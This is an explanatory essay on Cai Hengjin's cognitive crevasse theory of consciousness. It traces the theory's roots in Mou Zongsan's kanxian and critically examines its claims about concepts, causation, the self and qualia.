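# Cai Hengjin's cognitive crevasse (认知坎陷) theory of consciousness

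## Who is Cai Hengjin, and how did his theory develop?

The cognitive crevasse theory is an account of what consciousness is and how it arose. Its main author is Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University in central China. Cai holds that the physical world is continuous and that minds cut it into discrete units of meaning, such as "bottle" or "horse", which can pass from one mind to another. In Cai's view, these units, called cognitive crevasses (认知坎陷), together make up consciousness, which is real and can act on the physical world.

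Cai has a doctorate in space physics from the University of Alaska Fairbanks. He is now a professor of management science and engineering, and of software engineering, in Wuhan University's School of Computer Science. He is also deputy director of the Mind Computing Committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. His co-author, Tianqi Cai, has a master's degree in software engineering from the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse and a doctorate in management science and engineering from Wuhan University. She is on the faculty of the School of Innovation at the Hubei Institute of Fine Arts and is a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. Her research interests are natural language processing, blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and conscious AI systems that would use blockchain.

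These details come from *Cai and Cai's Canxian*, a summary of the theory on the website of Closer To Truth, an American television series about science and philosophy. Both Cais verified the text on September 12, 2025, so it is good evidence of what they believe, but it is not an outside assessment. Any claim in it that the theory solves an old problem is the Cais' own.

### Background concepts

Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt qualities of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives examples such as running one's fingers over sandpaper, smelling a skunk and feeling a sharp pain in a finger. In each case, there is something it is like to be the person having the experience. It is hard to deny that qualia exist in this broad sense, but philosophers disagree about which mental states have them and how they relate to the physical world.

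The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why physical processes in a brain come with felt experience at all. A neuroscientist might trace a pain from the damaged skin to the brain and explain why the person pulls the hand away, but still not know why it hurts. The philosopher David Chalmers named the problem in the 1990s to separate it from questions about memory, attention and the control of behaviour, which may be very difficult but look like questions ordinary science can answer.

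Substance dualists think the mind is a second kind of thing, separate from matter. Physicalists think that everything is physical, minds included, but they disagree about what follows. Reductive physicalists think that a pain is a process in the nervous system, just as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, and that a full description at the lower level leaves nothing out. Non-reductive physicalists agree that the mind is made of nothing more than the nervous system, but they think minds have properties and causal powers that the lower-level description does not capture. One common argument for this is that an octopus and a human might both be in pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, so no single description of neurons can be what "pain" means. Eliminativists think that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist.

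The Cais are non-reductive physicalists. They call their position "Canxian Monism", after their English name for the crevasse. It is a monism because they recognise only one basic kind of thing, physical process. They present it as a way to avoid both dualism and eliminativism. They say consciousness is a form of organisation that grew out of physical processes and has principles of its own.

The Cais also accept downward causation, the influence of a higher level of organisation on its physical parts. Their example is chopstick etiquette, a cultural rule that constrains how the muscles of a diner's hand move. If they are right, consciousness cannot be an epiphenomenon, a by-product that has causes but no effects. The example illustrates downward causation but doesn't prove it, because a reductive physicalist would reply that nerve signals already account for every movement of the hand, and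 that "etiquette" is shorthand for a pattern in many people's brains.

### Mou Zongsan and the word 坎陷

The second half of Cai's term, 坎陷 (kanxian), goes back to Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), one of the leading Confucian philosophers of the twentieth century. The word is hard to translate, but it suggests sinking or descending, as into a pit.

Mou grew up in rural Shandong and studied philosophy in Beijing. He left the mainland when the Communists took power in 1949, and taught in Taiwan and later in Hong Kong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mou Zongsan (Mou Tsung-san) (1909—1995)*, everything he wrote in his last thirty years was part of a conversation with Immanuel Kant, and he translated all three of Kant's *Critiques*. Mou also thought Confucianism was unequalled in cultivating moral conduct, and he wanted to know why a culture with that strength had not produced its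 own scientific revolution or democracy.

Mou's answer starts with two kinds of knowing. Kant had argued that people know things only as they appear through the mind's own forms and categories, such as space, time and causality. He held that only God could have intellectual intuition, which is direct knowledge of things as they are in themselves. Mou thought that denying this capacity to humans was Kant's greatest mistake. For Mou, the instant alarm someone feels on seeing a child about to fall into a well is a case of intellectual intuition. Confucians call this capacity 良知 (liangzhi), or innate moral knowing, and it involves no division between the knower and the thing known.

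Knowledge of that kind is no use for physics. A physicist has to stand apart from an object, and needs objects that can be counted, located and linked as cause and effect. So the moral mind limits itself by submitting to the forms and categories, and becomes what Mou called the "cognitive mind" (renzhi xin), which apprehends things as separate from one another and from itself. This self-limitation is the kanxian, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates as "self-negation" and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Confucianism* (2023) as "self-restriction".

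Mou applied the same idea to politics. Traditional Confucians had expected good government to come directly from a virtuous ruler, but they had no reliable way of passing power to virtuous people. Democratic elections, by contrast, are open to candidates of any character. Mou argued that moral reason must therefore limit itself and leave room for political institutions that run partly on their own rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought the Confucian ideal of sagely rule was impossible without such institutions.

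Closer To Truth translates Mou's phrase 良知坎陷 as "Conscience Trap". Mou meant that the moral mind deliberately gives something up to get something it needs, so "trap" wrongly suggests that it is caught.

Cai's term differs from Mou's by a single character, replacing 良知 (moral knowing) with 认知 (renzhi, cognition), but he keeps the central idea. Both men begin with a reality that is not divided into separate objects, and both hold that a subject divides it by its own act. Both also attribute causality to the subject. For Mou, the cognitive mind finds causal relations among things because it has taken on the categories that include them. The Cais, citing David Hume, argue that nobody observes a necessary connection between cause and effect in the physical world, and that minds create the connection to guide action.

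Cai's theory otherwise differs from Mou's in most respects. For Mou all of reality consists of mind, while for Cai only physical processes exist at the fundamental level and minds come later. Mou describes a descent from an infinite moral mind to a finite knowing one, whereas Cai describes an ascent from the single cell, whose membrane separates an inside from an outside. Mou's true self exists before the self-restriction and carries it out, but in Cai's theory the Self is the first crevasse. Mou also accepted Kant's system as a good analysis of how finite beings experience the world. The Cais deny that the mind's basic structures, including causality, are innate, and say that they took shape over the long and contingent history of life.

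Cai also drops the moral purpose that Mou gave the mind's self-restriction, since his organisms form crevasses because doing so helps them survive. Mou would hardly have welcomed this as a continuation of his work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his fellow Confucians found it entirely unacceptable to treat moral value as a matter of survival or satisfied desire. Cai does not quite do that, but the summary of his theory gives moral value no special place.

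Cai also changed kanxian from an act of the mind, as it is in Mou's writing, into a product of one. There are countless cognitive crevasses, and people can pick up and use those that others have made. Cai's whole account of culture depends on this change, and nothing in Mou's self-restriction corresponds to it.

Mou never explained how to tell a real intellectual intuition from something that merely feels like one, and critics have often objected to this. Cai avoids the objection by leaving out intellectual intuition, but he also gives up Mou's explanation of how anyone knows about the undivided reality beneath ordinary objects, which is that intellectual intuition reveals it. Cai says that this reality is a continuous four-dimensional spacetime, but that is a concept from physics, and concepts are crevasses. He presumably has to treat the description as a very successful crevasse, not as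 a view of the world before minds divided it. This position is defensible but more modest than the confident statement that the raw world contains no objects.

Cai's borrowing of the term from Mou is documented, but any deeper influence is a guess based on the resemblance between their ideas. Mou appears in Closer To Truth only in a closing note about the name, and the references there include Hume, Kant and Daniel Dennett but nothing by Mou.

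### From "cognitive attractor" to Life++

Cai originally called the crevasse a "cognitive attractor" in English. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system settles from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom. The name suits a physicist, and it fits both the pit in the Chinese word and the idea that many similar events end up as one unit. But an attractor doesn't require a mind, and a crevasse exists only because some subject has made it. The Cais may have dropped the name because of this difference, though they give no reason in their note on the change.

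They now write "cognitive canxian", which they pronounce "can-shian", and have made a verb from it, "canxianize". The spelling is their own. In pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, 坎陷 is kanxian, and c stands for a "ts" sound. English-language scholars of Mou also write kanxian. "Crevasse", a translation of the same word, conveys the sense of a hollow but not of sinking.

The dates of the theory's early development are harder to establish. Closer To Truth credits Cai with 30 years of research on consciousness and intelligence, which would put the beginning in the mid-1990s, but it gives no dates for any steps before 2025, including the change of English name. It cites two works by the Cais, both from 2025 and both on PhilPapers, an online index and archive of philosophy.

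*The Origin, Evolution, and Future of Consciousness* is the more general of the two. The summary cites it for the theory's core claim that a mind merges similar but distinct physical processes, scattered across space and time, into one repeatable unit. An organism that can do this is no longer tied to the physical causes acting on it at that moment. This is mainly a theory of how a mind comes to have concepts such as "horse" and "bottle". It leaves open why thinking about a horse, or being kicked by one, should feel like anything.

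*Qualia as an Embodied Meaning Interface* takes up that question. The Cais propose that felt experience evolved as a quick way for the specialised systems of a complex body, such as the nervous, immune and hormonal systems, to act together. They also apply the framework to the hard problem, so the theory must explain experience as well as thought.

Cai's research has led him to propose three stages, which he calls Life, Life+ and Life++. Life is biological evolution, including the cell and its membrane. Life+ is human civilisation, in which crevasses circulate among people and build up into a culture. The meaning of a historical site, for example, can outlast the physical remains and have more influence than they do. Life++ is the symbiosis of humans and machines.

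The theory's mechanism for Life is the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and its mechanism for Life+ is the passing of concepts from one mind to another. Closer To Truth gives no comparable mechanism for Life++. Cai requires that a crevasse be usable by other minds, which suggests a possible mechanism in which machines take up human concepts and contribute some that humans can use. The three-stage scheme leaves open whether such a machine would need a Self of its own, with a boundary like the cell's.

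## What is a cognitive crevasse, and how do shared ones make a culture?

The Cais define a cognitive crevasse as a cognitive subject's "creative, non-linear editing" of four-dimensional spacetime, which includes everything that happens anywhere and at any time. The subject may be a person or a much simpler organism. The editing is creative because, in the Cais' view, the raw world has no ready-made objects or events for a mind to copy.

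"Non-linear" is the least clear word in the definition, and Closer To Truth doesn't explain it. In film, non-linear editing lets an editor join shots from anywhere in the footage in any order. That sense suits the theory, in which a mind treats widely separated parts of the world as one thing. The word also has a mathematical sense that would fit Cai's older name, "cognitive attractor", since only a non-linear system can have several separate attractors.

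The definition describes a cognitive crevasse as an act of editing, but a note at the end of the same summary describes it as the product of that editing. The Cais' account of culture depends on the second sense.

The Cais also compare this editing to the epoché of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. In an epoché, a philosopher stops taking for granted that the world exists independently and attends to how things appear. The comparison doesn't help much, because an epoché takes deliberate effort and doesn't divide anything, while the Cais need something that any creature with concepts does all the time.

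### From many events to one horse

Closer To Truth lists "horse", "bottle" and "flight" as examples but doesn't work through any of them. On the Cais' account, a child might acquire the concept "horse" roughly as follows.

A girl on a farm sees a brown mare grazing. Physically, the scene is an enormous number of moving molecules, with no perfectly sharp line between the mare and everything else. Air moves in and out of the mare's lungs, the grass she eats becomes part of her body, and mud sticks to her hooves. The girl still picks her out as one thing. That afternoon the mare gallops past in a different light, and the girl takes her to be the same thing. A week later she sees a white foal on another farm and groups it with the mare, despite their different size, colour and place. The Cais use the term "conflation" for this merging of many similar but distinct physical processes into one unit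 that can recur.

The girl can now do things that no single encounter with a horse allowed. She can attach a word to the unit and use that word for horses she has never met. She can teach the unit to her brother and use it when no horse is present, for instance to plan a ride to town on market day. Her brain still obeys physics, but her actions no longer depend only on what is in front of her.

"Flight" involves even more conflation. A bee, an albatross and an airliner stay up in quite different ways, but we call all of it flight because for most purposes the differences don't matter.

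The Cais say that the processes a mind merges are similar, which limits how much the mind creates, because the similarity must exist before the merging. Horses share ancestors and a body plan even if nobody notices. A child could also group brown horses with brown bottles, but knowing that something belonged to that group wouldn't help her judge whether she could ride it. Nature also has some discreteness of its own. Every electron has exactly the same charge, and an atom absorbs light only at certain energies. The Cais could answer that "electron" and "atom" are crevasses like any others, but they would still have to explain why these work so much better than the alternatives. It seems safer to claim only that nature offers far more similarities than any creature could use, and that a creature's needs determine which of them become units.

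In neuroscience, Yang's *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) proposes a similar distinction between two systems in the brain. System C represents continuous quantities. It lets an animal that has seen predators running at 10 and 20 kilometres an hour anticipate one running at 15, but it depends on current sensory input. System D uses discrete symbols, which do not depend on the present scene and can be carried across time and between individuals. Yang models conscious access as the translation of continuous states into symbols, together with a return path that links the symbols back to perception and movement.

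Yang expects the translation to have a measurable effect. If a volunteer looks at pictures that change in small steps from a horse into a donkey, activity in System C should also change in small steps. With conscious access, these graded differences should give way to categories, so that all the pictures the volunteer sees as horses produce much the same pattern.

If the collapse Yang predicts turned up, it would show how a brain might carry out conflation, and the Cais could use that. It would not show that the resulting concepts have causal powers of their own. Nor would it be evidence for the Cais' view of the world, because both of Yang's formats are in the brain and the proposal leaves open whether the world outside contains objects. Yang also deliberately sets the hard problem aside.

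### What "non-local" means

The Cais describe the physical world as strictly local and consciousness as non-local, and they want this contrast to replace the old one between matter and mind. In physics, a process is local if it is directly affected only by what is right beside it, as a stone is by the hand that throws it. Any influence from farther away must cross the space between, no faster than light. The concept "horse", by contrast, covers animals that lived centuries and continents apart, and a person who has the concept can act today because of a horse that died years ago or a foal due next spring.

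The Cais' "non-locality" concerns what a concept covers, and differs from non-locality in quantum physics. Measurements of two entangled particles far apart can be correlated, and John Bell proved in 1964 that theories of a broad class, in which all causes are local, cannot reproduce every correlation that quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments have since found correlations that those theories cannot reproduce. A concept can be non-local in the Cais' sense without any such correlations. When someone in Wuhan thinks about horses in Mongolia, nothing passes between the thinker and the horses, and every step in learning the concept was local, from the light entering the eye to the sound of a teacher's voice.

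The website of Closer To Truth, Kuhn's series, lists the Cais under non-reductive physicalism, which fits this reading. *A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) sorts theories into ten broad categories, with a separate one for quantum theories.

The other half of the contrast, that the physical world is strictly local, is hard to defend given the experiments on quantum entanglement. The Cais would do better to claim only that physical causes are local at the scale of bodies and brains, which is all their argument needs.

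The Cais have a good reason to draw this contrast, because they want a real difference between mind and body without the second kind of substance that dualism requires. Physical processes organised to be about things elsewhere might supply that difference. But philosophers already call this aboutness intentionality, and Franz Brentano argued in 1874 that it distinguishes the mental from the physical. How matter comes to be about anything is still an open problem, and renaming aboutness "non-locality" doesn't solve it. A paper map of Mongolia also covers distant places, yet it has no mind. The Cais would presumably reply that the map is about Mongolia only because people can read it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the readers' own concepts come to be about Mongolia.

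### Transferability and culture

The Cais say a viable crevasse must be transferable, meaning that other minds can understand and use it. It isn't clear whether this applies to every crevasse or only to those that become public knowledge. A frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving has grouped many different events in a way that gets it fed, but it never teaches the grouping to another frog, so it has a crevasse only on the second, looser reading. That reading fits the theory better, because the Cais trace the Self, which they count as the first crevasse, back to single cells, which existed long before there were cultures to share anything.

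A teacher can't put her own crevasse, such as the grouping "horse", directly into a child's head. She points and says "horse", and the child has to rebuild the grouping from a few examples, perhaps calling cows horses until somebody corrects him. The philosopher W. V. Quine showed how much pointing leaves open by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life or a collection of rabbit parts, and the pointing fits all three. Two people can therefore never be quite certain that they have the same crevasse. The Cais' test of usability largely avoids this problem. If a buyer asks for a horse and the seller brings one, they share the concept well enough, whatever each of them pictures.

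Crevasses spread and evolve within what the Cais call a cognitive community, producing a shared web of culture and meaning. "Evolve" may mean only that they change, since Closer To Truth describes neither selection among them nor any other mechanism for the change.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's account of how ideas spread would fit Cai's theory. Sperber argues that people mostly rebuild ideas instead of copying them, and that an idea stays stable in a culture when many minds tend to rebuild it in the same form. Each rebuilding introduces small differences, so ideas can also drift. Sperber calls the stable forms "attractors", a word Cai also used, but this isn't evidence that either took it from the other.

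The Yellow Crane Tower in Wuhan, where Cai works, is a good example of a historic site whose meaning has outlasted and outweighed its physical remains, though the Cais don't name one themselves. By tradition, the first tower was built in 223. War and fire destroyed it and its successors many times, most recently in 1884. The present tower dates from 1985, has a concrete frame and stands about a kilometre from the old site. People still call it the Yellow Crane Tower and visit it as such, in large part because of a famous eighth-century poem by Cui Hao.

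The tower's meaning outlasted its timber because it had more carriers, namely the copies of the poem and the people who knew it by heart. A fire that can destroy a tower in a night would have to reach all of them to destroy the meaning. That meaning was also influential enough to lead a modern city to put up a very large building.

A meaning still needs some physical carrier, though no particular one, and it can be lost while the carrier survives. Stonehenge is still standing, but nobody knows exactly what it meant to the people who built it, because that meaning stopped being passed on. The Cais should expect such losses if a crevasse lasts only as long as minds keep passing it on.

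### Causation re-engineering and Hume's problem

The Cais define intelligence as causation re-engineering, the ability to find and use crevasses to build new causal paths. They start from the premise that physical causality is too complicated to follow. A traveller can't work out what every molecule in the horse, the saddle and the road will do, so she relies on a much shorter chain: horses carry people, this horse knows the road, so mounting it will get her to town.

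Closer To Truth calls this "psychological causality" and describes it as teleological, or directed at a goal. The traveller starts from the outcome she wants and works back to what she should do now. The horse and the road behave exactly as physics requires, but the journey would not have happened without her plan, and in that sense the path is new.

The Cais say that all advanced intelligent activity has this form, from scientific discovery to art. The claim is easier to apply to science, where a chemist with the concept "acid" can predict what will happen in a flask without tracking individual molecules. A composer may be building a path to an audience's emotions, but a definition this broad does little to explain what makes one mind more intelligent than another. The Cais' summary doesn't propose a measure, though the number of goals a mind can reach, or how remote they are, might provide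 one.

The Cais also offer psychological causality as an answer to David Hume. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the first arrive and the second leave, but nothing that forces the second to move. Hume concluded that the idea of a necessary connection comes from habit, because after enough similar cases the mind expects the second event on seeing the first. The Cais propose that minds create the connection because a creature that treats events as connected can act accordingly and gain a survival advantage.

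So far this is very close to Hume's view, since Hume also placed the necessity in the mind. The Cais add an evolutionary reason for the habit, which Hume could not have given because he wrote 120 years before *On the Origin of Species*.

This is separate from the problem of induction, though Closer To Truth presents it as addressing that problem. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when people expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has. Hume asked what justifies it. Logic alone can't, because there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience can't justify it without circular reasoning either, because "induction has worked so far, so it will go on working" is itself an induction.

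An evolutionary account is circular in the same way. If a habit of inference kept someone's ancestors alive, it worked for them, but that doesn't show it will keep working. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken that learns to expect food from the farmer every morning and is right each time, until the morning when the farmer wrings its neck.

A later puzzle is more awkward for the Cais because it concerns grouping. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that people examine before some future date and find to be green, and for anything else that is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit both groupings equally well. But someone who groups things by "green" will expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, while someone who uses "grue" will expect them to be blue. If minds make their own groupings, the Cais need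 to explain why only some are a sound basis for prediction. Evolution can explain why humans have the concept "green", but it can't guarantee that the concept will keep producing correct predictions.

The Cais have therefore explained why people rely on induction, and plausibly, but they haven't justified it. Hume's own answer had the same limit.

A tension over causality matters more for the rest of the theory. The Cais say that minds made causality itself over the long history of life, but also that local causality governs the physical world and that consciousness has real causal power. If causality began with minds, it is unclear what caused anything before them, including the first cell. The best way out is to separate regularity from necessity. On this reading, events follow regular patterns whether or not anyone is watching, and minds add the idea that they have to. But the same must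 apply to crevasses, so saying that a concept has causal power would mean only that behaviour reliably varies with it. This claim is weaker than the one the Cais seem to want, but easier to defend.

### Chopsticks and the exclusion argument

The Cais use chopstick etiquette as an example of downward causation. One rule, common in China and Japan, is that diners shouldn't stand their chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because this resembles the incense that people burn for the dead. If a diner is about to do this but remembers the rule and lays the chopsticks down, the rule appears to be the reason the muscles of the hand moved differently.

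The diner learned the custom in childhood, when correction by parents changed the child's brain. That is ordinary causation from earlier events to later ones, and no physicalist would object to it. The Cais make the stronger claim that the higher level acts on its own lower-level components, but the muscles of a hand aren't obviously components of a custom. Their claim makes more sense if the higher level is the diner's present grasp of the rule and the lower level is the brain activity that makes up that grasp. The question is then whether the grasp does anything that the brain activity doesn't.

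The Cais have reasons to want downward causation to exist. *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*, a paper on theories of this type, gives two reasons besides intuition for holding that conscious processes have real effects. There is some empirical evidence of such effects in people and some animals, and a theory should be able to explain how consciousness could have evolved in a world that began without it. The second reason matters especially to the Cais, because crevasses that had no effects could not have helped any organism survive, but it is only a reason to hope that downward causation exists.

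The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists can't give the mind a causal role of its own. His general exclusion argument long predates the Cais' 2025 papers, but it applies directly to them. Physicalists usually accept that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of the diner's hand is a physical event, so signals in the brain and nerves are enough to produce it. Non-reductive physicalists hold that the diner's grasp of the rule is something over and above those signals. But an event doesn't normally have two separate sufficient causes. Two marksmen might hit the same target at the same instant, when either bullet would have been enough, but it's implausible that every polite gesture involves a coincidence of that sort. It follows that, on this view, the diner's grasp of the rule plays no part in causing the movement.

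Kim concluded that, for a physicalist, either the grasp of the rule is identical to a physical process and has that process's effects, or it has no effects.

One response is to deny that physical causes are always sufficient. Information Philosopher's *Quantum Physics and the Problem of Mental Causation* does roughly this. It defends a downward causation in which thoughts can cause actions without being determined by earlier events and the laws of nature, and calls the result an "emergent dualism" of mind and matter. The Cais reject dualism, so they can hardly accept this response.

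A better reply is to question whether the rule and the nerve signals are competing causes. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so what made the difference was that the triangle was red, and "scarlet" is needlessly specific. But redness and scarletness don't compete to cause the peck, since being scarlet is just one way of being red.

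The diner's behaviour likewise depends on the rule rather than on the exact firing of each neuron, which is like the exact shade of red. The rule could be present in the brain as any of a vast number of slightly different patterns of activity, and with any of them the diner would have put the chopsticks down on the table. Without the rule, the diner might well have left them standing in the rice.

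Kim would not have accepted this, because he thought a cause has to produce its effect, and showing that behaviour depends on the rule doesn't show that the rule produces anything. Someone who shares his view of causes will find the objection strong. The Cais have little reason to accept it, because they agree with Hume that nobody finds a necessary connection in nature. Their answer to Hume did little for induction, but it helps them here, because the rule qualifies as a cause if causation in the world is a matter of what reliably depends on what.

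The reply still supports less than they claim. It adds no new force to the physics of the hand, and many reductive physicalists could accept all of it. It also applies to things without minds. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a square peg fails to fit a round hole because of its shape and rigidity, whatever its atoms are doing, and these are higher-level causes too. And a practised diner lays the chopsticks down without thinking about the rule, so the etiquette can affect the hand even if nothing the diner consciously feels does.

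## How does the theory explain the self and felt experience?

The Cais say that cognitive subjects make all crevasses, so they need to explain where the first subject came from. They answer that the oldest crevasse is the Self, and that it began with life, in the membrane of a single cell.

### From membrane to Self

According to Closer To Truth, the Cais reason that an organism has to distinguish itself from its environment before it can form any concept. A single-celled organism does this physically, with a membrane that keeps its own chemistry in and most other chemicals out. The Cais call the inside "me" and the outside "not-me". They describe this boundary as the "initial material carrier" of the Self and hold that all other crevasses came later and depend on it.

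They don't explain the dependence in detail, but they may have in mind something like the way bacteria find food. *E. coli* swims towards sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and it keeps going in the same direction for longer if the level is rising. Sugar is food only for something that can take it in and use it. A lifeless planet could have sugar and arsenic, but they wouldn't be food or poison, because nothing there could gain or lose by either. Groupings like "food" and "danger" therefore depend on an inside whose survival is at stake.

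Like other crevasses, the Self merges many events into one unit. A cell, for example, remains the same cell even as it replaces its molecules.

### Who made the first crevasse?

This explanation may be circular. If every crevasse needs a subject to make it, and the Self is a crevasse, then some subject made the Self. The Self can't have made itself, because it would have had to exist already. If an earlier subject made it, that subject also had a Self, which another subject must have made.

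This objection doesn't appear in Closer To Truth, but the Cais in effect answer it by insisting that the first boundary was physical. Certain fatty molecules form closed bubbles in water without any subject to do the editing, because one end of each molecule attracts water and the other end doesn't.

This stops the regress, but a membrane that formed without a subject doesn't fit the Cais' definition of a crevasse. By calling the membrane a "carrier", they may mean that the Self is something else, perhaps the cell's way of treating whatever is inside it as its own to maintain. That looks more like a crevasse, but then the cell is the subject that made it, so a subject existed before the Self.

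In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things in a way that could help. A cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes those molecules. Each depends on the other, but cruder versions of both could have developed together. The Cais could likewise say that a cell becomes a subject as it maintains its boundary, without an earlier subject. They would have to make a small change to their definition, so that a subject makes every crevasse except the first. Requiring a subject to maintain its boundary would also helpfully exclude soap bubbles, which have an inside and an outside but do nothing to keep them apart.

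The theory has to make a second exception for the Self, which can't be transferred from one person to another. A girl can teach her brother the concept "horse", and even the concept "self", but she can't give him her own Self to use.

### Is a membrane self-awareness?

A cell can maintain a boundary without being aware of anything. In *自我意识的心理地理学探原*, Gao Xinmin and Guo Jiajia (2021) put two things at the core of self-consciousness: the self as subject, and the subject's reflexive awareness of itself. A bacterium falls well short of this because, although its behaviour protects what is inside its membrane, nothing suggests that it has any notion of itself as the thing it protects.

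Some animals distinguish self from world in a more sophisticated way, though perhaps still without self-awareness. A male cricket chirps loudly enough to overwhelm his own hearing, but his nervous system dampens its response to sound at the exact moment of each chirp, so he can still hear other crickets in between. He need not have any thoughts about himself to separate his own sounds from those of others.

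In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify the Evolutionary Purpose of Consciousness*, the philosopher Carlos Montemayor discusses an evolutionary account in which self-awareness developed last. On this account, the first stage often triggers a survival response, such as fleeing or freezing. The second, general alertness, lets animals pick out smoke from everything else going on and learn that it comes from fire. Only humans and some other animals developed the third, reflexive consciousness, which in its complex form lets them reflect on themselves and on their past and future.

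The Cais put the Self first, but the two orders conflict only if "self" means the same thing in both. An organism could well have maintained a boundary before there were any concepts, but it could hardly have known that it was a self. The labels "me" and "not-me" obscure this difference, because a cell has an inside without being able to think "me".

The Cais also leave a large gap between the cell and the person. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells, each with a membrane, but a person has one Self. Something must have replaced all those small boundaries with a large one, and Closer To Truth does not explain how this happened.

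One candidate is the skin, since Nagataki (2016), in *Touching the World as It Is*, proposes a "skin-self" in criticizing Descartes's dualism. *Touching and being touched* (2023), a paper on self-touch, adds a reason why touch might matter more than the other senses. People who touch themselves are both the subject and the object of the touch, and the paper treats this as a template for experiencing oneself as the subject and object of feelings and intentions. A baby who grabs a rattle feels it only in her hand, but when she grabs her foot she feels it in the foot as well, so she can find out what belongs to her. The Cais could put a step like this between the membrane and the reflective self. It would explain how a person acquires a single bodily boundary, though an animal might learn where its body ends without reflecting on it.

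### Descartes and Dennett

René Descartes tried to doubt everything, including whether he had a body, but he couldn't doubt that he was thinking. He concluded that he must exist: "I think, therefore I am." The Cais say that the membrane gives this conclusion a physical basis that existed before any thought did.

This misses the point as a reply to Descartes, because he was asking what he could be certain of, while the Cais are asking how selves began. Descartes could doubt that membranes exist. A philosopher can be surer of his thoughts than of his cells, even though he could not think without cells. The membrane is more relevant to Descartes's further conclusion that the thing that thinks is not physical, because the Cais offer a physical starting point for it.

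Wang Shipeng (2020), in *自我研究的“现象学转向”与自我悖论新解*, traces a related paradox from Descartes and Hume to Kant. Every experience seems to need a self to have it, but nobody can experience that self. Hume reported that when he looked inward he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. The Cais could reply that Hume looked in the wrong place, because the Self began as the edge of a body, which anyone can see. But people who look at a body see an organism, and the paradox is about whatever has that organism's experiences.

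Wang traces the paradox to common-sense self-knowledge, which led philosophers to think of the self as unified, simple and continuous. Wang argues that the self is layered and open. This view would fit the Cais' theory quite well, since the membrane could be the bottom layer, with the self that people ordinarily talk about far above it.

The Cais also contrast their view with Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*, which they say explains the subject away as a functional illusion. Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps to predict whether the chair will tip over, but nobody will find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett thought that the stories people tell about themselves likewise revolve around a self that is not any part of the brain.

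However, Dennett also thought that boundaries become important as soon as something starts to preserve itself, because it would waste effort trying to preserve the whole world. He found a minimal biological self in this, so he and the Cais start from a similar idea. But Dennett regarded even the simplest self as an abstraction, a principle by which an organism is organised, while the Cais want a Self that is real and has effects. The Cais also say that consciousness is a form of organisation, so the disagreement may be smaller than they make it sound.

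### Pain as a common signal

The Cais' account of qualia starts from a practical problem in large organisms, which they call the "functional modularity coordination dilemma". A complex body has specialised systems that work in different ways and at different speeds. Nerves carry electrical impulses in milliseconds, hormones travel in the blood and can take minutes or hours to act, and some immune responses need days. When something goes wrong, all these systems have to support a single course of action.

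When a hiker sprains her ankle, fibres tear, small blood vessels leak, and damaged cells release a mixture of chemicals. Even if the ankle's state depended on only 300 quantities, each either high or low, it would have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the hiker needs only one bit of information to know that she should stop putting weight on it.

In the Cais' account, qualia do this compression by turning a complicated bodily state into a simple "meaning condensate", such as "pain = avoidance needed", which all the systems can use at once. The Cais call this an embodied meaning interface and compare it to a high-priority, low-bandwidth communication protocol. It resembles the step that produces "horse", since both turn many different physical events into one usable unit. Pain carries somewhat more than one bit of information, because a burn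 and a cramp feel different and call for different treatment.

Pain is plausibly useful. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, for example by chewing their tongues or walking on broken bones. But most of them also lack the nerve signals that normally lead to pain, so their injuries don't show whether the feeling or the signals normally prevent such harm.

A lot of coordination happens without the feeling. A hand jerks back from a hot pan before the person feels pain, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. A patient under general anaesthesia feels nothing, but the body still responds to surgery by releasing stress hormones such as cortisol. The Cais' claim is therefore more convincing for the slower, more flexible parts of the response, such as choosing an easier path, asking for help or being careful on that slope next time.

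Plants pose a different difficulty, because they have a fast common signal that coordinates distant parts of the organism, yet few biologists think that they feel anything. When a caterpillar chews one leaf of a thale cress, a wave of calcium spreads through the plant, and within minutes leaves that the caterpillar hasn't touched begin to prepare their defences. A body's need for such a signal therefore doesn't prove that the signal has to be felt.

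### How far can an evolutionary argument go?

The philosophers Christian de Weerd and Leonard Dung examine this type of reasoning in *How to Live in the Moment* (2025). They use the term "evolution-first" for an approach that treats evolutionary considerations as the primary evidence about what consciousness is, what it does and which creatures have it. Their main example is Walter Veit's work, not the Cais'.

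Veit, like the Cais, treats feeling as evolution's solution to a problem that complexity created. Veit argues that animals became much more complex during the Cambrian explosion, between about 540 and 520 million years ago, and so faced harder choices about how to use their effort. An animal might have to weigh a stronger immune response against its other needs, or find the best way to steal an unguarded fledgling from a nest. Veit says it needs a common currency to compare such different options, and that good and bad feelings provide one. The animal does whatever feels best, or least bad. Veit therefore thinks feeling settles trade-offs between actions, whereas the Cais think it lets the body's systems work together.

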